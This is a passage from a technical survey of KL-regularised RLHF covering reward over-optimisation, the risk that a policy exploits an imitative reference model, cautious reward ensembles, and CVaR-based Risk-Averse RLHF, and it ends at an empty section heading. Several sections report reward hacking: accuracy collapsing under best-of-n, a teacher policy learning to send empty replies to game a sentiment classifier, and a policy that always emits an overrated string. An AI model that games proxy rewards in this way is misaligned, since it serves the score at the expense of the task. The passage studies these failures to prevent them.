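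This pattern produces over-optimisation even when every distribution is normal. With one Skywork model on grade-school problems, correct answers averaged 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and wrong answers averaged 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. For normal distributions with these values, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp( 3.9/β − 2.65/β² )

The first term comes from the gap in averages and the second from the gap in variances. If half of the reference model's answers are correct, the policy's share of correct answers rises to 81% at β = 1.36, where the divergence is 1.07 nats. It falls back to 50% at β = 0.68, where the divergence is 5.3 nats, and lower values of β make the policy less accurate than the reference model. The real scores of wrong answers in this set are skewed towards low values, so the turning point would probably come at a lower β, but the decline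 does not require heavy tails.

Yano and colleagues observed such declines with best-of-n sampling. With the same Skywork model, accuracy across all problems rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, where the divergence is about 8 nats. On the problems they class as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. They chose these problems because accuracy declined on them, so the selection explains part of the fall. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall figure would see steady improvement.

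Prompts also differ in the shape of their score distributions. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated a tail measure for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses each, and found that it varied widely. They use "heavy tail" to mean that many scores lie near a fixed maximum, so their results do not apply directly to the theorem about unlimited rewards. The results do suggest that a single setting will be too cautious for some prompts and too loose for others.

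### When the reference model is an imitation

The reference model is trained to imitate people, but it assigns some probability to things those people would never do. This makes it a less sensible standard of behavior than the arguments so far assume. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a capable policy can exploit this flaw in the reference model.

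Their first point follows from the direction of the divergence. Training an imitator keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and RLHF keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small, but neither limits KL(policy ‖ people). If people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%, KL(people ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. For a policy that copies the imitator, KL(policy ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

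Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behavior, each written as a program, and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose an event occurs that never appeared in its training data. For every program that explains people's behavior, there is another that is identical until this event and then switches to maximizing reward. Both fit the training data equally well, and the second is longer only by the code needed to describe the event and the new goal.

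If that extra code is 20 bits long, the imitator gives the switch a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A policy that makes the switch then has a divergence of at most 13.9 nats from the imitator, however long it acts. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly.

Another experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment in the student's replies. The policy's architecture capped its total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode, which is less than 0.08 nats per token.

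An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats of divergence, the policy learned to send empty replies, and the student then usually did the same. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns, because once the silence had become a pattern, Mixtral predicted that it would continue, and further empty turns added almost nothing. With 10 nats, the policy did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%.

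The experiment provides good evidence for counting total divergence instead of divergence per token. Compared with shorter conversations with the same total divergence, longer ones had empty replies about as often at 10 nats and more often at 20.

The experiment supports the theorem less directly. A neural network is not the idealised imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that they did not confirm one of the argument's premises, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple. Staying silent is a simple policy, but its simplicity does not come from being optimal. They also assume that far fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who keeps saying nothing. That is plausible for classrooms, but a base model learns from web text, which includes many broken transcripts, and it may be predicting those correctly. A reference model fine-tuned on good demonstrations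 would probably find silence less likely. Like the theorem about heavy tails, this theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the KL limit but leaves open whether training would reach it.

A proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of people's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns. If three explanations give an action 2%, 1% and zero, it gets zero. The resulting probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, a policy's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. No one has a practical way to build such an imitator at scale.

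### Repairing the reward

Every failure above requires a reward that favors the wrong response or at least does not disfavor it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a divergence penalty leads to near-optimal behavior only if the reference policy or the proxy reward is already good enough. This suggests improving the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating responses, and reports that policies trained on it without a KL penalty perform well despite diverging far from the reference model.

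A common way to make rewards more cautious is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Developers have combined the scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

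cautious reward = −β · log( average of exp(−r/β) over the reward models )

An imagined adversary can shift weight towards the reward models with the lowest scores, but incurs a penalty of β for each nat of divergence from equal weights. The adversary's best choice is an exponential tilt towards low scores, the opposite of the policy's tilt towards high rewards. When β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the formula gives roughly the mean score. As β approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

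The overrated string from the four-response example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose eight of ten reward models score it 5 and two score it −3.

| Rule | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Exponential formula | 0.08 | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 0.84 | −1.72 | −6.84 |
| Lowest score | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

If the models agree about the other three responses, using the mean of the ten scores as the reward at β = 0.5 reduces the string's share under the optimal policy from 51.5% to 4.1%. Using the exponential formula reduces it to less than one in a million. The variance rule is a poor approximation at low β, where it gives a lower reward than any of the ten models does.

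The formula also gives some protection against heavy-tailed errors. With ten reward models, the cautious reward exceeds the lowest score by at most 2.3 · β, so an extremely high score from one model has little effect.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the opposite sign by averaging over the unknown reward in the Bayesian reading of RLHF. This version raises the reward of uncertain responses, so representing uncertainty does not automatically produce caution. Their work is purely theoretical, and they use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty only for simplicity. With five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. For strongly heavy-tailed uncertainty, they suggest CVaR instead.

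Disagreement among the reward models reveals only errors that they do not share. If all ten give the string a score of 5, every rule in the table returns 5. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, such as scoring long responses too highly.

Too much caution also hurts performance. The theory of Wang and colleagues helps to explain why optimising the worst-case reward did so much worse in their experiments than optimising the worst-case regret. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 2, 1.8 and 0, and an adversary can change the rewards by one unit in total. To reduce the policy's reward, the adversary lowers the reward of the response the policy uses most, so the best defence is to split evenly between the top two, regardless of which has the higher proxy reward. To increase regret, the adversary raises the reward of a good response that the policy underuses.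 The best defence is then to give the top response a probability of 60% and the second 40%.

The regret method still requires knowing how wrong the reward might be. In the four-response example, the string scores 5 and the next-best response scores 2. If the adversary can change the rewards by a total of less than 3 units, the exact solution produces the string every time. That solution does not depend on the reference model, so the string's low probability under that model offers no protection.

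Moya and colleagues show that a method using only prompts, responses and the checker's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because this data looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Such a method may still succeed on particular tasks. To get the missing information, they add audits, in which someone establishes whether an accepted answer is correct, and they adjust training to move away from the errors found. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the audits reversed the fall. Their guarantee requires audits that cover every kind of accepted error the policy produces.

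## What changes when a risk measure is added to the KL penalty

The cautious rewards of Hahami and colleagues protect against possible errors in the reward model. CVaR is computed from rewards assumed to be correct, and it protects against the chance that a policy that usually writes good responses will sample a bad one. Adding CVaR to a KL-penalised objective can change the optimal policy a great deal or not at all, depending mainly on whether CVaR applies to the reward alone or to the regularised return G.

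### CVaR and its threshold form

Let Z be a random outcome, such as the reward of a sampled response. The tail threshold at risk level α is the smallest value η for which Z falls at or below η with probability at least α. In finance this is the value at risk. If Z varies continuously, CVaR is the average outcome at or below the threshold:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z ≤ η ]

This formula can give the wrong value when a single response has a high probability. In the four-response example, the reference model gives the insult (reward −3) 10% of the time and the ordinary reply (reward 1) 60% of the time. The worst fifth of its output consists of all the insults and a sixth of the ordinary replies, so CVaR at α = 0.2 is −1. The formula would count all the ordinary replies and give 0.43. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* gives the general rule that CVaR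 is a weighted average of the value at risk and the losses beyond it.

A form that covers both cases comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, whose technique finds the threshold and optimises CVaR at the same time:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[ (η − Z)₊ ] }

The term (η − Z)₊ is the shortfall, which is η − Z when the outcome is below η and zero otherwise. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, but it also increases the shortfall of every outcome below η, which lowers the expression by the same amount multiplied by 1/α times the total probability of those outcomes. The expression therefore increases until a fraction α of the outcomes lies below η. For the reference model at α = 0.2, the expression is −3 at η = −3, −1.5 at η = 0, −1 at η = 1 and −3.5 at η = 2. The maximum is −1, at the threshold of 1.

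### Entropic risk

Entropic risk uses every outcome instead of cutting off a tail. For a parameter λ other than zero, it is

(1/λ) · log E[ exp(λZ) ]

A positive λ makes the largest outcomes dominate the average, so the measure is risk-seeking. A negative λ makes the smallest outcomes dominate, so it is risk-averse. For the rewards of the reference model in the four-response example, whose mean is 0.90, it gives these values:

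| λ | −10 | −1 | near 0 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk | −2.77 | −0.82 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 4.31 |

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) describes this quantity as a certainty equivalent, the fixed payment that a decision-maker with a given attitude to risk would value as highly as the gamble. As λ increases, the certainty equivalent rises from the gamble's minimum payoff through its mean to its maximum.

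CVaR and entropic risk respond differently to the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles CVaR. This scaling property is one of the conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) shows that CVaR is coherent even when single outcomes have positive probability. Entropic risk at λ = −1 would fall from −0.82 to −3.70 if all the rewards in the example doubled, so a developer who uses entropic risk has to choose λ again for every new reward model, as with β.

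### Where the risk measure goes

With the tail taken separately for each prompt, CVaR can enter the objective in two places:

CVaR of the reward: E_x[ CVaR_α( r(x, Y) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

CVaR of the return: E_x[ CVaR_α( G(x, Y) ) ]

Here Y is a response the policy draws for prompt x. At α = 1, both objectives reduce to the standard one. Liu and colleagues use CVaR of the return. Chaudhary and colleagues also describe their method as CVaR of the sum of the reward and the KL term, because they want risk to reflect the quality of the language as well as the task score. However, their algorithm selects the responses the reward model scores lowest and uses the KL term only when it updates the policy on them.

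The tail can also be taken over a whole batch of prompts. Suppose four responses to a hard prompt score −3, −2, −1 and 0, and four responses to an easy prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 4. At α = 0.25, the tail within each prompt is its single worst response, and the two worst responses average −1. The worst quarter of the batch is −3 and −2, both from the hard prompt, which average −2.5. A batch tail therefore focuses training on hard prompts, as Chaudhary and colleagues intend, but it can ignore a bad response to an easy prompt.

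A batch tail also depends on how rewards compare across prompts, which preference data do not determine. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every reward for the hard prompt would leave the reward model's training loss unchanged but move the whole batch tail to the easy prompt. Tails within prompts would contain the same responses as before. The problem does not arise in Chaudhary and colleagues' experiments, because their rewards come from classifiers that score sentiment or toxicity on a common scale. With a reward model trained on comparisons, taking the tail within each prompt or first putting the prompts' rewards on a common scale would be safer.

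### CVaR of the reward

With CVaR on the reward alone, the threshold form turns the problem into a familiar one. For a fixed η, the policy has to maximise

η − (1/α) · E[ (η − r)₊ ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the standard objective with −(η − r)₊/α in place of the reward, so the optimal policy is again an exponential tilt:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( −(η − r(y))₊ / (αβ) ) / Z_η

Z_η makes the probabilities sum to one, and the objective's value is η + β · log Z_η. The remaining step is to find the η that maximizes this value.

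Capping every reward at the threshold η and lowering the KL coefficient from β to αβ gives the same policy. At α = 0.1, differences in reward below the threshold count ten times as much as in the standard objective. Differences above it don't count, so responses there keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

In the four-response example with α = 0.1 and β = 1, the best threshold is 1. The table compares the resulting policy with the risk-neutral policy at β = 2, which has almost the same divergence.

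| | Reward | Reference model | CVaR of reward, α = 0.1, β = 1 | Risk-neutral, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 53.9% |
| Very good reply | 2 | 29.9% | 33.2% | 44.3% |
| Insult | −3 | 10.0% | under 0.001% | 1.2% |
| Repetitive string | 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.105 | 0.102 |
| Mean reward | | 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Average of worst tenth | | −3.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

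The CVaR policy uses all of its KL divergence to remove insults, while the risk-neutral policy uses part of its divergence to make the very good reply more common, which raises the mean reward but leaves some insults.

The difference is larger when rewards vary smoothly. Suppose rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the worst tenth averages −1.75. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, optimizing CVaR of the reward raises that average to 0.31 and the mean to 1.00, at a divergence of 0.87 nats. A risk-neutral policy with the same divergence has a higher mean, 1.32, but its worst tenth averages −0.44 because the risk-neutral tilt shifts the whole distribution upwards instead of cutting away its lower part, as the CVaR tilt does.

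Capping the reward also limits how much the policy gains from the overrated string, at least while β is high enough. If people would rate the string −3, the true average of the worst tenth would be 0.96 for the CVaR policy in the table and 0.25 for the risk-neutral one. But the threshold can rise as β falls, and the protection then disappears abruptly:

| β | String under the risk-neutral policy | Best threshold for CVaR, α = 0.1 | String under the CVaR policy |
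|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 14.1% | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 51.5% | 5 | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.5, a policy that always gives the string has a worst-tenth average of 5, because every response scores 5. Its divergence of 6.9 nats gives a KL penalty of only 3.5 units of reward. This is the safest policy by the reward model's scores, and the most cautious objective favors it more strongly than the risk-neutral one does. CVaR reduces the policy's risk of low-scoring responses, but it doesn't reliably protect against errors in the scores.

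### Why the reward version has local maxima

The jumps in that table occur where a different threshold η becomes the best. At α = 0.1 and β = 1, the value η + β · log Z_η has a peak of 0.89 at η = 1, another of 0.80 at η = 2, and a far lower one at η = 5. The policy at η = 2 gives the very good reply 99.7% of the time, and training would have to pass through worse policies to get from there to the better one at η = 1. The next table shows policies that never insult anyone and differ in how often they give the ordinary reply. The very good reply and the string share the remaining probability in their original proportions.

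| Share of ordinary replies | Average of worst tenth | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 1.50 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 66.7% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Even a few ordinary replies lower the average over the worst tenth of replies. Once ordinary replies fill that tenth, adding more reduces the KL divergence without lowering that average further.

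The reason is that CVaR is convex in the policy. For a fixed η, the threshold form is linear in the policy's probabilities, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex. A blend of two policies therefore has a CVaR no higher than the average of their CVaRs. For example, a policy that always scores 1 and a policy that always scores 2 have an average CVaR of 1.5, but at α = 0.1 an even blend has a CVaR of 1. The standard objective has a single maximum because its reward term is linear and its penalty term, −β · KL, is concave. With a convex term in place of the linear one, the objective can have more than one maximum.

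Finance uses CVaR partly because it is easy to optimise in portfolio problems. Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio calculations often reduce to linear programming, which has no false maxima. An investor who splits money between two assets receives a blend of their returns, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. But a policy that splits its probability between two responses gives each user only one of them, so a good response cannot offset a bad one.

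Risk-seeking objectives avoid this difficulty because the average of the best fraction α is concave in the policy, as is entropic risk with a positive λ. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) train models whose responses will later go through best-of-n selection, which also makes the reward term nonlinear in the policy. Their algorithm repeatedly approximates that term linearly at the current policy and improves the policy against the approximation. They prove that it converges to the optimal policy for best-of-n, but the proof relies on the objective being concave. The same algorithm could be run with CVaR, using the capped reward at the current threshold as the linear approximation, but the proof would not apply.

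How much trouble this causes depends on the distribution of rewards. If they follow a normal distribution under the reference model, the value has only one peak. Several peaks appear when rewards form separate clusters, as the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2 on competition mathematics often did.

The reference model itself can be a local maximum. At α = 0.05, the worst twentieth of its responses in the example are all insults. Reducing insults from 10% to 9% leaves the worst twentieth unchanged and adds a little divergence, so the objective falls slightly. The objective starts to rise only once insults make up less than 5% of responses. The dip is just 0.017 units deep, but the CVaR term has zero gradient at the starting point because all the responses in the tail have the same reward. If the insults varied in severity, the gradient would not be zero, but at first training would make only the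 more severe half less likely and treat the milder half like polite replies.

This is a reason to start with a high α and lower it gradually. At α = 1 and β = 1, the standard tilt reduces insults to 0.12%. If α then drops to 0.05, the threshold is already at the ordinary reply and the trap is gone. Chaudhary and colleagues take this kind of schedule from earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning, which introduced it to deal with local optima.

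### CVaR of the regularised return

Moving the KL term inside the risk measure changes the result completely. The ordinary tilted policy π* gives every response the same return, β · log Z. The average of the worst part of a distribution can never exceed the average of the whole, so for any policy

CVaR_α(G) ≤ E[G] = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ β · log Z

All returns under π* are equal, so its CVaR is also β · log Z. The ordinary tilted policy therefore already maximises CVaR of the return at every risk level. It is the only policy that does, because any other policy has a positive divergence from π* and therefore a lower average return.

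The two objectives rank the same policies differently in the four-response example, with α = 0.1 and β = 1:

| Policy | CVaR of reward, minus β · KL | CVaR of return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Reference model without insults | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary tilted policy | 0.64 | 1.38 |

The high value in the last row comes from the insult. The tilted policy lowers the insult's probability from 10% to 0.12%, which makes its log-ratio −4.38. Its return is therefore −3 + 4.38 = 1.38, the same as for the very good reply. Once a harmful response is rare enough relative to the reference model, its return is no longer low, so it no longer falls in the tail.

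The argument holds not only for CVaR but for any risk measure that never exceeds the mean and that gives a constant outcome its own value, including entropic risk with a negative λ. The objective also has no false maxima in the space of all policies, because if the returns differ, shifting a little probability from the responses with the lowest return to the one with the highest raises the CVaR.

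CVaR of the return therefore penalises unequal returns, which are a sign that the policy has not yet reached the ordinary optimum. Liu and colleagues define a frontier as the best CVaR of the return that their model can achieve at each risk level. This frontier would be a flat line for a model that could represent any policy.

The result extends to tails across a batch, with one difference. The return of π* is constant for each prompt, but β · log Z(x) varies between prompts. For any threshold η, Jensen's inequality gives

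E[ (η − G)₊ ] ≥ E_x[ (η − E[G | x])₊ ] ≥ E_x[ (η − β · log Z(x))₊ ]

The first step holds because the shortfall is a convex function of G, so variation in G within a prompt can only increase the average shortfall. The second holds because no policy has an average return above β · log Z(x). Both steps are equalities for π*, so it has the smallest average shortfall at every threshold and hence the highest CVaR.

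π* may no longer be the only optimal policy, though. Suppose two prompts are equally common, β · log Z is 0.5 for the hard one and 3 for the easy one, and α = 0.5. The hard prompt's returns then fill the tail, so on the easy prompt, any policy whose returns all stay at or above 0.5 is as good as π*. Applying the risk measure to a batch's tail can therefore leave behavior on easy prompts largely undetermined, even with the KL penalty.

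### Why the risk level can still matter

These derivations assume that the policy can take any form, that training reaches the optimum, that β stays fixed and that G determines which responses are in the tail. Real training can violate each of these assumptions.

A network may be unable to represent π*, and then the risk measure can change which policy is best. In the four-response example, a very limited model might be able to produce only the reference model without insults and the tilted policy for β = 2. With β = 1 in the objective, the average return is 1.23 without insults and 1.32 for the tilted policy, so the tilted policy is better under the standard objective. Their averages over the worst tenth are 0.89 and 0.86, so the policy without insults is better under CVaR at α = 0.1. A large model is far less limited, but it has to use the same weights for thousands of prompts, and α could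 influence which prompts it handles less well.

Training may also stop early. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero and G is the reward. A small α then concentrates the first updates on the lowest-scoring responses, much as CVaR of the reward would. As these responses become rarer, their returns rise, and the objective starts to differ from CVaR of the reward. A run that ends well before the optimum can therefore produce a risk-averse policy, even though the objective has the same solution at every α. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the weights bring no first-order improvement, but this does not guarantee that the network has reached π*.

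An adaptive β can make the outcome depend on α too. Chaudhary and colleagues update β with the target-divergence controller, using only the low-reward responses they select. These responses tend to have negative log-ratios because training has made them less likely. For the tilted policy at β = 1, the average log-ratio over the worst tenth of rewards is −0.43, while the true divergence is 0.31 nats. A controller given only those responses would estimate a divergence well below its target and keep lowering β. The effective penalty would then be weaker than in a risk-neutral run with the same target, so it would be hard to attribute any difference between the two runs to risk aversion alone.

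The derivation's premise does not hold when a method selects responses by reward. An insult that has become rare still has a reward of −3, so it remains in the tail whenever the policy produces it. Such a method can make harmful responses less likely than they are under the ordinary tilt. It does not exactly match either objective, and its behavior depends on the details of the update.

### Risk measures inside the KL penalty

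The value of the ordinary optimum is itself an entropic risk. Written out, β · log Z is

β · log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ]

where the average runs over the reference model's responses. This is the formula for entropic risk with λ = 1/β, which is positive and therefore risk-seeking. In the four-response example, the reference model's average reward is 0.90, but the best KL-regularised policy has a value of 1.38 at β = 1. The value exceeds the average because the policy can choose the better responses more often, and the penalty determines how far it can do so.

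Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, use the general relation between KL divergence and entropic risk. Stated for rewards instead of their costs, it is

λ > 0: entropic risk = max over π of { E_π[r] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

λ < 0: entropic risk = min over π of { E_π[r] + (1/|λ|) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

When λ is positive, the maximising distribution is the usual tilt towards high rewards. When λ is negative, an imagined opponent chooses a distribution tilted towards low rewards. At λ = −1, that distribution gives the insult a probability of 88%, and the resulting value is the −0.82 in the earlier table.

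Bhole and colleagues apply the relation to control problems in which both the agent's choice of action and the environment's response can vary. They give each a KL term with its own weight. The weight on the agent's choices must be positive, while the weight on the environment can be positive, which makes the agent plan for good luck, or negative, which makes it plan for bad luck. Some of the most convenient mathematics, including solutions that an algorithm can estimate by sampling alone, requires the two weights to be equal. Risk-averse planning can't meet this requirement because its weight on the environment is negative.

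When a language model answers a single prompt, all the randomness comes from its own choices, and it can avoid a bad response by making it less likely. A risk measure on the return therefore does not change the optimal policy. An agent that uses tools or talks with a person over several turns faces outcomes it does not choose. The same response can then lead to different returns, so α would change the optimal policy.

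The KL penalty also has a reading as protection against errors in the reward. Ortega and Lee showed for single decisions that maximising a KL-regularised reward is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary who lowers the rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended this to sequences of decisions and worked out which changes the adversary may make. Let Δ(y) be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of response y. The changes must satisfy

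E_ref[ exp( Δ/β ) ] ≤ 1

so lowering some rewards requires raising others. Against a given policy, the most damaging choice is Δ(y) = β · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]. The reward that remains is r − Δ, which is exactly the regularised return G.

For the tilted policy at β = 1, the adversary lowers the string's reward from 5 to 1.38 and raises the insult's from −3 to 1.38. All responses then have the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by changing their probabilities, as in a Nash equilibrium. Brekelmans and colleagues use this equality to check whether a trained policy is optimal, and they show that it does not hold for suboptimal policies.

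CVaR corresponds to a different adversary, who cannot alter rewards but can multiply the probability of any response by up to 1/α. When CVaR applies to the reward and α = 0.1, this adversary can make insults up to ten times as common, so the policy has to make them extremely rare. When CVaR applies to the return of the tilted policy, all responses already have the same return, so changing their probabilities has no effect.

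The KL penalty guarantees that, under any change the reward adversary is permitted to make, the policy's average reward is at least the value of its regularised objective. Suppose people would rate the string −3 instead of 5. That change alone is not permitted, but adding a constant to all the rewards makes it permitted and lowers the guarantee by the same constant. The guaranteed true average is then 1.11 at β = 2, about zero at β = 1 and −2.67 at β = 0.5, while the actual averages are 1.37, 1.40 and −0.68. The penalty therefore gives a useful guarantee against this error when it is strong, but almost none when it is weak.

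## Risk-Averse RLHF: the algorithm and its results

Chaudhary and colleagues presented Risk-Averse RLHF at NeurIPS in 2024. In the slides that accompany the paper, *Risk Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, they object that training on expected reward does not deal with "worst case prompts". Their method adds one step to PPO with a KL penalty. Before each update, the algorithm discards the highest-scoring responses and trains on the rest. It discards nothing at first and more than half of the batch by the end.

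Earlier work applied CVaR to the reward alone. Chaudhary and colleagues apply it to the reward plus the KL term, partly to make the risk measure cover language quality as well as the task score, and partly to fit existing RLHF code. In the ideal case, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds or from where the algorithm departs from its stated objective.

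### The gradient of a tail average

The method builds on a formula that Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived for improving CVaR from samples:

gradient of CVaR = E[ (R − η) · ∇ log π(y | x) | R ≤ η ]

Here R is the outcome of a response, η is the tail threshold, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the model's weights that makes the response more probable. Within the tail, R − η is never positive, so each update makes tail responses less probable in proportion to how far they fall below the threshold. Responses above the threshold do not appear in the formula, so they become more probable only because the tail responses become less probable.

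An ordinary policy gradient also subtracts a baseline from the reward, but any constant will do, because ∇ log π averages zero over all responses. It does not average zero over the tail alone, so the baseline now affects the result, and it has to be η. Tamar and colleagues show what happens if someone simply applies the ordinary gradient to the worst samples. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean θ that training can adjust, and α = 0.5. Raising θ by one unit raises the whole tail by one unit, so the correct gradient is 1. Without the baseline, the estimate is 1 − 0.80 · θ, which turns negative when θ exceeds 1.25. By then most of the bad outcomes have positive rewards, and the update makes them more likely. (The paper has the sign of θ the other way round, which puts the failure below −1.25.)

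They tried the correct version on Tetris with α = 0.05, under a scoring rule that favors clearing several lines at once. The trained player avoided building deep wells, which can score well when filled but leave the board dangerously high. Its average score was lower than that of a player trained with the ordinary gradient, but its average over the worst 5% of games was higher, which is the tradeoff a risk-averse method should make. In *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015) extended the approach to every coherent risk measure and proved that the CVaR formula also holds when outcomes are discrete rather than continuous.

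The main drawback is wasted samples. In the Tetris runs, only about 50 of the 1,000 games per update fell in the tail. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) is one of several attempts to reduce this waste, and it still lists sample inefficiency as a significant challenge for CVaR policy gradients.

### Why early risk aversion fails

An agent trained only on its worst episodes may never learn from its successes. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05, although the short path has the better average return.

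Standard CVaR training did not learn the long path. At times the agent took it in up to half the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so no update used them. In most updates, all the worst episodes met neither the guard nor the target and scored exactly −32. R − η was then zero for every episode in the tail, so the gradient was zero too. The insults in the four-response example also produced a zero gradient at α = 0.05. Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches make a nonzero gradient less likely in this situation. If a quarter of episodes tie for the lowest score, α is 0.05 and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance of getting a nonzero gradient within a million updates is below one in ten million.

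Their remedy starts with α = 1, lowers it steadily over the first 80% of training, and holds it at the target after that. They pair this schedule with a sampler that generates difficult conditions, such as mazes with a guard, more often. Both parts were necessary in the maze. With the schedule alone, the agent saw successful episodes on the long path but still settled on the short one, because the high early values of α weakened its risk aversion.

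Chaudhary and colleagues adopt the schedule but not the sampler, which in RLHF would draw hard prompts more often. Leaving it out may do less harm here than in the maze, where the agent had to choose between a good average and a good tail. A model that continues film reviews can learn to write positive text after both good and bad openings. Early in training, it needs examples of good continuations of hard prompts. The team therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and trains on full batches for the first iterations.

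### The training loop

In the film-review runs, each iteration has five steps:

1. The program draws 128 prompts, and the policy writes one response to each.
2. The reward model scores the responses.
3. The program keeps the B₀ responses with the lowest returns.
4. PPO updates the policy on those responses, using the reward minus the KL penalty. It also updates the value function, which predicts the return from the text so far.
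5. The controller adjusts β, using the divergence measured on the same responses.

The description of step 3 leaves some doubt about whether the program ranks responses by reward before or after the KL penalty. In that description, the fixed reward model supplies the returns, which would exclude the penalty, but the discussion of training curves uses "return" for the reward after the penalty. The choice could change which responses the program keeps. At the initial β of 0.2 and the target divergence of 6 nats, the penalty averages 1.2 units of reward. For comparison, the worst film-review prompts score about −3 and the trained models average between 1 and 2. Anyone reproducing the method may want to check the ranking step in the released code.

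The number of responses kept at iteration i is

B₀ = ⌈ B · max( α, 1 − K · (i − i₀) ) ⌉, with K = (1 − α) / ( ⌈ρM⌉ − i₀ )

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. B is the batch size, M is the number of iterations, i₀ is the number of warm-start iterations that use the full batch, and ρ is the fraction of training after which the share of the batch kept reaches α. The film-review runs used B = 128, M = 194, i₀ = 30, ρ = 0.95 and α = 0.4. The share kept therefore falls from iteration 30 to iteration 185, and K, the decrease per iteration, is 0.6/155, or 0.39% of the batch.

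| Iteration | Share of batch | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 100% | 128 |
| 60 | 88% | 114 |
| 100 | 73% | 94 |
| 140 | 57% | 74 |
| 185 to 194 | 40% | 52 |

The policy trains at the target risk level for only the last ten iterations, and over the whole run it uses about 73% of the responses it generates. Even the target is mild for this field. Greenberg and colleagues used values of α between 0.01 and 0.05, whereas a tail of 40% is too large to contain only rare events. For Jigsaw, one of the toxicity datasets, α was 0.2, so the final batches kept 26 of 128 responses. An α of 0.01 would have kept two.

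### How the update differs from the CVaR gradient

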